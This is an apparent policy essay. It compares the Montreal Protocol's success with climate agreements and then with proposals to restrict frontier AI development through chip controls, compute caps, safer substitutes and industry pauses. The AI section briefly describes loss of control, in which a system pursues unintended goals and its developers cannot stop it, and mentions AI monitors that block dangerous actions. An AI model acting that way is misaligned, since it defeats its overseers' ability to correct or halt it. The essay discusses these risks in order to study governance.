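Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett complains that the agreement does nothing about free riding. When the United States left for the second time in January 2026, it lost no trade benefits under the agreement.

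Climate negotiators could not simply have copied the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. CFCs were a few identifiable chemicals, but making or moving almost any product releases carbon dioxide. A ban on everything made with fossil fuels would stop most trade and hurt the countries that imposed it, so countries outside the agreement might not believe the threat.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a milder version in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would charge the same price for carbon and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. In his simulations, every country joins under some combinations of carbon price and tariff. But he assumes that outsiders have agreed in advance not to retaliate, a promise that Barrett and Dannenberg do not find credible.

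The climate club also has to make losing trade worse for a country than cutting emissions. In the five-country game, a country that stays out saves 3 points and loses up to 12 points of trade. If staying out saved more than 12 points, no country would join, even if all the others had. A country that depends on oil exports could easily save more by staying out than it would lose in trade.

### The European carbon border charge

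The European Union is trying to stop leakage with a charge on the carbon emitted in making certain imports, such as steel, aluminum and cement. The charge has applied since January 2026, and in 2027 importers will start buying the certificates to pay it. It starts small and will rise until 2034 as European producers lose their free allowances.

Suppose a European steelmaker pays €80 for each ton of carbon dioxide, and a foreign mill emits two tons to make a ton of steel. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes €160 per ton of steel. If the mill has already paid €30 per ton of carbon dioxide at home, the importer owes €100. A foreign government that prices carbon can therefore collect money that would otherwise go to Europe.

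Like the restriction that the Montreal Protocol's members considered impracticable, the charge depends on how a good was made. Europe makes this manageable by covering only a few basic materials and using standard estimates when a producer cannot supply reliable figures.

Barrett's analysis suggests that such a charge can reduce leakage but will not stop most free riding. A country that sells little steel to Europe would lose little. Even a large exporter can send Europe the steel from its cleanest mills and sell the rest elsewhere. A coal plant that supplies local households pays nothing. The charge only removes an outsider's price advantage, whereas Montreal's members threatened to cut outsiders off from their whole market for the chemicals.

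The evidence on how much leakage occurs is mixed. Studies of Europe's carbon market found little, but in 2015 Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr found that countries with Kyoto targets had increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without targets by about 8 percent.

### The missing CFC-11

Trade restrictions on non-members do not help when a member's companies cheat. Members report their own production and consumption, and a committee of ten governments names those that miss their targets and arranges help for them. That system did not detect a large illegal revival in the production of CFC-11, an insulating-foam chemical that every country was supposed to have stopped producing by 2010.

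Scientists detected the new CFC-11 emissions by measuring how much of the gas was in the air. They know roughly how fast sunlight destroys it, so they can calculate emissions from the change in the total. To take round numbers, if the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and loses 2 percent a year, the total should fall by 100,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 40,000, new emissions must have added the other 60,000. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher after 2012 than before, even though reported production was close to zero.

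The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. They could not locate the rest, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough.

China's government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. Members can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty, including trade in the chemicals, but exposure and Chinese enforcement were enough without suspending China's. The government had little reason to protect small companies that were breaking its laws, and it might have responded differently if the emissions had come from a major state industry.

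### The Kigali Amendment

The Montreal Protocol has also helped the climate a lot, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 estimate that it had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol aimed to. But many of the HFCs that replaced CFCs also warm the climate. Kyoto covered HFCs together with carbon dioxide, and Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate agreement modeled on Montreal might control them better.

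Kyoto's method was expensive. Companies in developing countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and sell them to rich countries. Barrett reports an estimate that some earned almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Paying directly for the destruction would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

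In October 2016, governments meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Countries are to cut their use of HFCs by 80 to 85 percent by 2047, with rich countries starting first, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. Full compliance would prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

HFCs do not deplete ozone, so the amendment tests whether the treaty's methods work on a purely climate problem. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified it by November 2026. The holdouts included Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Kazakhstan. Fear of losing trade may have helped, but the ban on trading HFCs with countries that have not ratified starts only in 2033. HFCs also share the features that made CFCs easier to control: a few chemical companies make most of them, alternatives exist for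 many uses, and the fund and licensing rules were already in place. The amendment's success so far is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work on carbon dioxide.

Funding is becoming a problem. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion from the fund for 2027–2029, an earlier allAfrica report says. In November 2026, governments agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new. They had provided a record $965 million for the previous three years, according to KT Press's *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

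Monitoring is also still weak. HFC-23 emissions estimated from air measurements differ from those that countries report, and one ton of the gas traps as much heat over a century as 14,000 tons of carbon dioxide. At the November meeting, civil society groups asked governments to fill the gaps in regional monitoring, according to KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. African governments proposed stronger licensing and customs training to stop illegal trade in refrigerants.

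## Replacing fossil fuels: scale, opposition and falling costs

The Montreal Protocol and its amendments cover a few families of chemicals. Fossil fuels supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them means changing power plants, vehicles, furnaces and boilers in every country. But since 2010 the alternatives have become far cheaper, which makes it possible to test whether emissions fall once a good substitute exists.

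### How the markets compare

| What governments restricted or would have to replace | Yearly value |
|---|---|
| The two main CFCs, worldwide, 1987 | $1.0–1.4 billion in sales |
| Lead in American gasoline, 1986 | $0.6 billion in extra refining costs |
| Sulfur from American power plants | $0.5–2 billion in control costs |
| Crude oil, worldwide, today | About $2.6 trillion in sales at $70 a barrel |

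The CFC figure is world output multiplied by the price at the time. The lead and sulfur rows show the cost of pollution control instead of sales, because refiners kept selling gasoline and most power companies kept burning coal. The world now spends about as much on half a day's oil as it spent on a year's supply of the main CFCs in 1987, after adjusting for inflation.

The value of the oil market is a better guide to how much income producers stand to lose, and so to how hard they will resist, than to the cost of replacing oil. A driver who buys an electric car also stops buying gasoline, which offsets some of the cost.

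### Equipment that outlasts the decision

The earlier controls mostly left existing equipment in place. Old cars could run on unleaded gasoline, coal plants could add scrubbers or burn cleaner coal, and household refrigerators kept the CFCs sealed inside them. By contrast, coal plants and gas boilers need new fuel every day, and no cheap device removes the carbon dioxide they emit.

| Equipment | Typical working life |
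|---|---|
| Car or household boiler | 15–20 years |
| Aircraft or ship | 25–30 years |
| Coal plant, steel mill or cement kiln | 40 years or more |
| Building | 50–100 years or more |

Owners have a reason to keep old equipment running even when the alternative is cheaper than buying the same equipment new. Suppose that electricity from a new coal plant costs $75 per megawatt-hour, of which $45 pays for construction and $30 for fuel and upkeep. New solar power at $43 is much cheaper than that. But the owner of an existing coal plant has already spent the construction money, so replacing its output with solar would cost $43 and save only $30.

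Distribution networks also make a fuel harder to replace. If a million households share the $300 million yearly cost of a city's gas pipes, each pays $300 a year. If half of them switch to electric heating, the rest pay $600 each and will complain to politicians who encouraged the switch.

In 2019 Dan Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing fossil-fuel equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide if used for its normal lifetime. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, estimates that the world can emit another 150 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, or 1,035 billion for the same chance of keeping it below 2°C. Since 2019 the world has emitted roughly 300 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, but it has also built new plants and vehicles. Keeping to 1.5°C would therefore mean scrapping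 a lot of working equipment, while keeping to 2°C might not.

### What happened to costs

The International Renewable Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable energy, publishes average costs for new projects around the world in 2024 dollars.

| | 2010 | 2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 41.7 cents | 4.3 cents | 90% |
| Onshore wind electricity, per kilowatt-hour | 11.3 cents | 3.4 cents | 70% |
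| Battery storage, per kilowatt-hour of capacity | $2,571 | $192 | 93% |

The agency calculates that 91 percent of the renewable capacity added in 2024 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant would have. Renewables made up more than 90 percent of all generating capacity added that year. That share overstates their contribution, because a solar farm produces about a sixth of what it would at full power around the clock, while a typical coal plant produces about half. The cost figures also leave out most of the expense of supplying customers when the sun isn't shining.

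Legal Planet objected that fossil fuels had no obvious replacement that packed in as much energy and was as easy to carry. That is still true of long flights, since a kilogram of jet fuel holds about fifty times as much energy as a kilogram of battery. It is much less true of cars. In 2024 more than a fifth of the new cars sold worldwide were electric, counting plug-in hybrids.

### Why emissions flattened instead of falling

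Growth in total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from cleared forests, slowed from 1.7 percent a year in the decade before last to 0.3 percent a year in the last one, according to the Global Carbon Project. But CICERO's *New figures confirm* (2025) reports that emissions from fossil fuels alone were 10 percent higher in 2025 than in 2015. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) cites a rise of only 1.2 percent since the Paris Agreement, probably because that figure includes land use, where emissions have declined.

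Global Carbon Budget researchers expect fossil fuels and cement to emit 38.2 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, down from the 38.4 billion that Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives for the year before. This would be the first annual drop since the pandemic year of 2020, but the uncertainty range runs from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise. Oil accounts for most of the expected drop, and coal emissions are still rising. Corinne Le Quéré, one of the researchers, expects a rebound "when the oil tensions go away", according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

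Rising demand is the main reason that cheap clean power has not done more to reduce emissions. CSIRO reports that growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles will avoid about half a billion tonnes of emissions in 2026, only two-thirds of what growing demand would add. To see how this can change, suppose the world uses 100 units of energy, 20 of them clean, and that demand grows by 2 percent a year and clean energy by 10 percent.

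| Year | Demand | Clean energy | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 110 | 32 | 78 |
| 10 | 122 | 52 | 70 |
| 15 | 135 | 84 | 51 |
| 20 | 149 | 135 | 14 |

In this example, fossil fuel use hardly changes for five years and then collapses, even though growth rates stay constant. Flat emissions therefore don't show whether the transition is succeeding or failing. The collapse depends on clean energy growing by 10 percent a year long after it has taken over the easy uses. Hydropower and nuclear power, which supply much of today's clean energy, have grown far more slowly than that.

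### Heat, grids and loans

Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that households and businesses use. Most of the rest is fuel burned for heat or transport. Heat pumps can warm houses, but they cost more to install than boilers. Cheap power from a solar farm also does not lower a household's bill if taxes and grid charges keep the price it pays for electricity high.

Some industrial emissions come from chemical reactions rather than from burning fuel for energy. Cement makers heat limestone to make lime (CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂), which releases more carbon dioxide than the fuel that heats the kiln. A plant running entirely on solar power would still emit more than half of what it does now. Most new steel comes from furnaces that use coal to remove oxygen from iron ore. Hydrogen can replace the coal, but hydrogen made without emissions is still expensive.

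Solar and wind farms also need connections to the grid. In 2023 the International Energy Agency counted at least 3,000 gigawatts of renewable projects waiting for a connection, half of them at an advanced stage. A developer can build a solar farm in a year or two, while a long transmission line may take a decade, much of it spent on permits and disputes with landowners.

Clean power is unusually sensitive to interest rates because almost all of its cost comes at the start. Repaying $1 million over 25 years costs about $71,000 a year at 5 percent interest and $127,500 at 12 percent. A solar farm that borrows at the higher rate, as many in poor countries do, has to charge nearly 80 percent more to cover its loan. A gas plant spends much of its money on fuel over its lifetime, so high interest rates raise its costs less. Mongabay also reports that banks increased their funding for fossil fuels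 by more than 20 percent in 2024, after a slowdown in the previous two years.

### Britain and other countries where emissions fell

CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew between 2016 and 2025 while significantly cutting their fossil emissions, up from 22 in the decade before. Together they produce 26 percent of the world's fossil emissions. India's fossil emissions, by contrast, are projected to rise 4.4 percent in 2026.

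Britain has cut its greenhouse gas emissions by more than half since 1990. Coal generated about two-thirds of its electricity then, and the last coal plant closed in September 2024. Several things that had little to do with one another brought this about:

- After the government privatized the electricity industry in 1990, companies built gas plants, which were cheap and emit less than half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity.
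- European limits on sulfur and other pollutants made old coal plants install expensive equipment or close by the end of 2015.
- A British carbon tax, charged on top of the European allowance price, reached £18 a tonne in 2015. It added roughly £16 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal but only £7 to one from gas.
- Guaranteed prices for wind power gave investors a reason to build at sea.

Coal's share of Britain's electricity fell from about 40 percent in 2012 to about 2 percent in 2019. Most of the coal plants dated from the 1960s and 1970s, so their owners lost few years of use, and only a few thousand coal miners remained to object. China's coal plants are on average less than half as old as Britain's were, and its coal industry employs millions of people.

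Britain's record is weaker outside the power sector. About three in four homes in England and Wales had mains gas as their only central heating in the 2021 census, and transport emissions have fallen only modestly. Some of the fall in national emissions came from factories closing and Britain importing more of what it buys. If the emissions from making those imports are counted, the fall is smaller but still large.

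American energy emissions fell by about a fifth between 2005 and 2024 without any national limit on carbon, largely because shale gas became cheaper than coal. Cheap rail transport had earlier helped to cut sulfur emissions, also unintentionally. In both countries, the changes in electricity generation fit the substitute explanation, since an alternative was ready and the old plants were near retirement.

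### Free riding or conflict at home

Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that political scientists have misdiagnosed the obstacle to climate policy. They reason that if free riding were the main problem, governments would make their policies depend on what others did, and few would act until a treaty restrained free riders. Using emissions and policy data, archives and interviews with officials, they find that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and whether or not such a treaty exists. In their account, policy depends on who wins the domestic conflict between the people and companies that would lose from it, such as coal owners, and those that would gain.

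Finland and Sweden taxed carbon before any binding climate treaty existed, which supports the view that domestic conflict over who gains and loses shapes climate policy more than concern about other countries free-riding. The European Commission's failed 1992 carbon tax proposal is harder to explain this way, because it was conditional on American and Japanese action. So is the US Senate's objection to Kyoto's exemption for developing countries, unless senators were using foreign inaction as an excuse to protect domestic producers. Aklin and Mildenberger, who favor the domestic explanation, accept that the two theories often predict the same behavior.

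Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, reply that standard models of collective action imply neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested. In these models, a free-riding government still makes the cuts that are worth their cost at home, with or without a treaty. It does not copy its neighbors, because their cuts either leave the benefit of its own next cut unchanged or, if the remaining pollution does less harm, reduce that benefit, so that it cuts less. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *Reply*, maintain that evidence for free riding is still missing.

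Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the logic, and their point considerably weakens the original tests. But it doesn't provide the missing evidence, and a theory that predicts some action, but too little, is hard to disprove.

Research is divided on whether countries respond to one another. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares pledges under the Paris Agreement with forecasts of what emissions would otherwise have been. For each ton the United States pledged to cut, the rest of the world pledged 2.5 to 10.8 tons. This is hardly consistent with other countries leaving the United States to pay for cuts, but it doesn't establish that American pledges caused the others. The ratio also measures pledges, which are easier to make than actual cuts, and it rises toward mid-century partly because the American share of emissions shrinks.

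Surveys suggest that voters care whether other countries act on climate change. Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in two experiments that people approved more of costly climate policy when other countries took part, because it seemed fairer and more effective, according to the University of Cologne's *Public more likely to support climate action if other countries commit*. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, ran three experiments in ten large emitting countries and found that other governments' pledges raised support only when they did not depend on other countries acting too.

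The best evidence for Aklin and Mildenberger's argument may be that most of the twenty largest emitters had no carbon price, although the IMF economists' estimates implied that domestic benefits alone would have justified one. Free riding can't explain why a government passes up a gain for its own people, but conflict between those who would pay for the policy and those who would benefit can. Free riding could still explain why few governments cut emissions further than domestic benefits justify.

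Opposition from households can be as hard to overcome as opposition from coal companies. *Exposure to Climate Policy Costs and Public Backlash* (2026) notes that people often punish their government for climate policies that affect them directly. It studies Germany, where the government proposed in 2023 to ban installing fossil-fuel heating. After months of public argument, the coalition passed a weaker law with long transition periods. German drivers and homeowners had not been asked to make a purchase comparable to a new heating system when CFCs were phased out.

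### The American withdrawal

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. It had left once before, in November 2020, and rejoined three months later under President Biden.

Free riding explains this poorly. Since the agreement penalizes nobody for missing a target, a government that only wanted to avoid the cost of cuts could have stayed in and done nothing. Federal policy at home has also gone beyond declining to pay:

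- A law of July 2025 ended tax credits for buying electric cars that September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar projects to qualify for theirs.
- In August 2025 the Interior Department halted work on Revolution Wind, an offshore wind farm near Rhode Island that was about 80 percent complete. A judge let construction resume a month later.
- In February 2026 EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and with it the federal limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles. States and environmental groups sued.

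The Clean Air Act's endangerment test, which the Ethyl case had interpreted broadly for lead, was the legal basis for those limits. EPA now argues that the act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change. If the courts agree, a later president could not restore the limits without a new law from Congress.

Stopping a nearly finished wind farm saves the country little and costs its investors a great deal. Doing so looks much more like one side of a domestic conflict using its turn in power than a country holding out for a better bargain. American emissions may still fall by 1.3 percent in 2026, according to the Global Carbon Project, mainly because coal use is falling after a spike in 2025.

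### Ritchie's comparison with acid rain

In Scientific American's *The World Solved Acid Rain. We Can Also Solve Climate Change*, Hannah Ritchie, a researcher at Oxford and Our World in Data, argues that countries installed scrubbers because the cost was significant but bearable, and that cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are now making the cost of cutting carbon bearable too. Early targets for sulfur and CFCs were too weak, and governments tightened them later. She sees the same pattern under the Paris Agreement, with projected warming by 2100 now around 2.6°C, a degree lower than the 2016 projection. She also thinks the stance of individual leaders matters more than their party, since George H. W. Bush, a Republican, signed the American acid rain law.

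Her comparison of costs is the strongest part of her argument. When she wrote, about one in seven new cars was electric, and within a year it was more than one in five. But a power company that installed a scrubber could keep its plant, its coal and its customers, whereas a solar farm takes business from the coal plant. As solar power gets cheaper, switching costs buyers less but threatens coal owners more, so falling prices can strengthen both the case for acting and the opposition to it.

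Ritchie's argument about targets is weaker. The Paris Agreement lacks the trade restrictions that supported the Montreal Protocol's rising targets. Much of the improvement in projected warming comes from cheaper technology and from national policies that a later government can undo. Bush's example also may not apply today, because Congress has grown more partisan since 1990. Margaret Thatcher, whom Ritchie praises for taking climate change seriously early on, kept Britain out of the 1985 sulfur agreement.

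Ritchie concedes that climate change will be harder to solve, because solving it means rebuilding the systems that supply energy, transport and food. Her comparison works best for electricity and cars, where buyers can already choose a cheaper or similar product without the emissions. In 2026, cement, steel and long flights are closer to where refrigeration was in 1987, with likely substitutes but none yet on sale at an acceptable price.

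## AI: concentrated developers, missing substitutes and the price of restraint

Some people who want governments to limit advanced AI cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presents a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to the most advanced AI. Scher lists Montreal alongside arms control agreements only to show that such limits have some precedent, and he does not expect limiting AI to be easy. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that no country has withdrawn from the Montreal Protocol.

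Others think the comparison is misleading. When Tom Dlal celebrated the ozone treaty's anniversary on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024, one commenter replied that ozone depletion was an "exceptionally easy" problem because few factories made the chemicals, which industry could easily replace. Another answered that only a handful of companies, all in one country, had the most capable AI models, so a temporary pause would not be hard either.

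The first commenter exaggerates, since nobody sold a CFC substitute for most refrigeration in 1987. But the exchange raises the right questions about AI: how many companies a government would have to control, and whether anything could replace what they make. It leaves out how much those companies would lose.

### Three harms with different remedies

AI could do several kinds of harm, whereas CFCs did one main kind, which governments could end by stopping production. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by whether they come from people misusing a system, from the system's own behavior or from its wider effects on society. The table gives one example of each.

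| Harm | How it happens | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone uses a working system to write malware or design a pathogen | Limits on access, and defenses elsewhere, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Loss of control | A system pursues a goal its developers did not intend, and they cannot stop it | Limits on training, and tests before a company uses a model even internally |
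| Economic displacement | Systems do people's jobs well enough to replace them | Retraining, income support or taxes |

Of AI's harms, economic displacement is the least like the pollution cases. Drivers wanted octane, and refiners found ways to supply it without lead. But an employer who replaces workers with AI is paying for it to do their jobs, which is what harms the workers, so a safer system that did the same work would displace just as many people. Most proposals to limit frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, address loss of control and the worst kinds of misuse rather than displacement.

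### Few developers and even fewer chipmakers

Five American companies train most of the leading models: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Several Chinese companies are close behind. The industry is therefore about as concentrated as CFC production was in the 1980s, when five companies made CFCs in the United States and at least thirteen made them worldwide.

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs many of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. DuPont, by comparison, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Scher estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the main processing part of every AI chip. Large data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much power. A center with 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia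 chip, draws about as much as 50,000 average homes.

The US government already restricts exports of these chips. In late 2026, lawmakers were negotiating three bills that would tighten the rules, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. One would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. Such rules use the chip bottleneck to keep China behind, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply, which would weaken the bottleneck.

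In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes allowance trading for compute, the processing power used to train and run models. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-risk training, and developers would need permits for their share. Developers with good safeguards would need fewer permits, so a training run of 100 units might require 80 permits from a careful company and 150 from a careless one.

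Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm". CFC sales were a good measure of future damage, but a chip can spend years training dangerous models, running harmless ones or sitting idle. Regulators would therefore have to monitor how companies use the chips they already own. Scher says methods for doing this are still at an early stage.

### How long control of chips would last

A limit on compute works only while dangerous systems need more compute than it allows, and better algorithms keep lowering that need. Suppose the compute required for a given level of performance halves every h months. A model that now needs N times the limit will fall within it after

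t = h × log₂N months

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, though their data were compatible with five to fourteen months. The table applies those figures to a model that today needs ten times the computing limit.

| Halving time | Time until a developer could train the model within the limit |
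|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months |
| 8 months | 27 months |
| 14 months | 47 months |

Rich countries stopped producing CFCs a little over eight years after signing the Montreal Protocol. A fixed limit on compute could become useless in less than half that time.

The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. A limit might slow that progress, because researchers need chips for their experiments. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past improvement came from methods that help mainly at large scale, which a developer under a limit could not fully use.

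*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes lowering the limit as algorithms improve and letting only one international laboratory exceed it. Scher would also ban research on better algorithms, though he admits that other countries would find it hard to check compliance. Lowering the limit would also bring more people under it, and Scher's treaty would already apply to anyone with the equivalent of eight H100 chips, which together cost $200,000 to $300,000.

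Open-weight models are harder to control, because anyone can download their trained parameters and no government can recall the copies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the leading models. If that lag held, a pause by the leading American companies alone would barely delay the spread of a dangerous capability, because other developers would soon reach the same level. Those developers might then slow down, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and model outputs. The real lag may be longer than estimated, because developers can train a model to do well on the tests used for comparison.

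AI meets the concentration condition for now, and chip production is more concentrated than CFC production was. Controlling chips could probably slow the development of the most capable new systems for a few years, but it would do little about a dangerous model already released.

### What would play the part of an HFC

A substitute for today's general-purpose AI would have to do most of the same work without the danger. One candidate is a set of narrow systems, each built for a single task. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins but cannot do office work or write software. Hausenloy and colleagues would start with systems like this for medical research. Narrow systems are much less likely to escape human control, but some could still help someone design a pathogen.

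Another candidate is a general system that does not act. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One main part would produce theories to explain what it observes, and the other would use those theories to answer questions and state how uncertain each answer is. They supported the proposal with theoretical arguments and a research plan, but reported no tests of a working system against the leading models.

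Even if it worked, such a system would not do everything that customers now pay for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use its Claude models to write software and handle office work. A system that only answers questions would leave many steps of that work to people. If a user connected it to other software and kept asking which action would best achieve a goal, it would become an agent. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to check the actions of other AI systems and block dangerous ones. In that role it would be more like a scrubber than a substitute, because those systems would stay in use.

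Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to carry a "safety tax", meaning they will be less capable or more expensive. They concede that such designs have little experimental evidence behind them, and that the ones they discuss could not compete with ordinary models trained on more compute. This disadvantage alone need not rule them out, since companies developed costlier substitutes for CFCs once governments had agreed on binding limits.

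In 1987, however, the chemical companies already knew roughly which molecules they were looking for. Nobody can reliably estimate what a safer AI system of equal ability would cost, and researchers have not agreed on a test that would prove it safe. General-purpose agents therefore lack a ready substitute, although narrow systems may replace them in some scientific work.

### What restraint would cost

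Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. Both numbers are rough, and he is comparing yearly sales with the value of a company. World sales of the two main CFCs were only about $1.0 billion to $1.4 billion in 1987.

Anthropic's revenue is a fairer comparison. The company published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The table uses figures from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). US rules require audits of the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not the half-year accounts, so the last row is less certain.

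| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.39 billion | $2.98 billion |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion |
| First half of 2026 (treated as unaudited) | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion |

After inflation, Anthropic alone took in about four to six times as much in those six months as the world's producers earned from the two main CFCs in all of 1987. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year. According to Hindustan Times, $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge, mainly because the company had become more valuable, so the loss is a poor measure of what the business costs to run.

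Anthropic has also made agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centers over the next decade, according to a *New York Times* tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The tally is not audited, and the final bill could be lower because some of the agreements are conditional. A company with such commitments needs its sales to keep growing.

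The price of restraint depends on what governments ask companies to give up. Anthropic would lose about $5.4 billion from six weeks without sales, at its April to June revenue rate. A pause in training new models would cost much less at first, because the company could keep selling its existing ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that even if AI stopped improving, businesses would be using only 5 or 10 percent of its possible value. The figure is a guess by someone who sells the product, but he is right that businesses have yet to use much of that value.

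A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms as the earlier example of ten countries. Suppose a pause costs each of two developers $1 billion in postponed sales, and a company that pauses alone loses another $5 billion in sales to its rival. Each company's pause also makes a disaster less likely, which is worth $2 billion to each of them. A company then loses $4 billion if it pauses alone and gains $3 billion if both pause. But it gains $7 billion if only its rival pauses, so a promise to pause is not enough.

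Stopping the development of more capable AI systems would not meet the condition of cheap abatement, though a short delay that bound every leading developer might. Outsiders have little evidence for estimating the cost of longer delays, which would also postpone any medical and scientific benefits.

### Developers for and against limits

The industry has begun to divide over regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to add rules to its AI safety law. Fortune (2026) reported the request and the suspicion that tougher rules would also shield the company from competitors. On 9 September, OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements and common standards on when development should slow or stop.

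Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to the "handful" of companies with the most capable systems. He also predicts that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. If the law defined the frontier by the best models at the time, a model as capable as today's leaders could later no longer be covered. A fixed threshold would avoid that but would cover more developers every year.

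Three days later Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities until safety research could catch up. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) discusses a legal obstacle to doing this by private agreement, which is that competition law restricts what rivals may agree to. The CFC producers avoided most of this problem because governments set the limits on output.

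Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that customers will avoid AI agents that do not do what they ask, and that companies are liable for the harm their systems cause (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety without asking anyone else to wait. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly thinks a company should pause if it finds its own product unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Zuckerberg repeated his position later in September (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*).

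Zuckerberg is right that customers will punish some failures, and the Muse delay fits the earlier model, in which a cut that pays for itself needs no treaty. But customers have less reason to avoid a product that mainly harms other people. Drivers bought leaded gasoline for decades while it poisoned children. Liability can provide part of the missing incentive if a victim can prove who caused the harm and the company can afford to pay, but neither is likely after a very large disaster.

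The companies that want limits depend on frontier AI far more than Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising. The CFC case would suggest the opposite, since DuPont could break with its industry partly because it had so much else to sell. The likely explanation is that Anthropic and OpenAI are asking for rules that would leave them in business and bind their rivals too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus this way, concluding that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down further only if the whole industry does. He also finds that the company's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

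Amodei went somewhat further on 30 November, in a second essay that also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. He asked Congress to let the government halt models that are too dangerous. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying he wants a law because only a law can make every company comply. The same day, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's.

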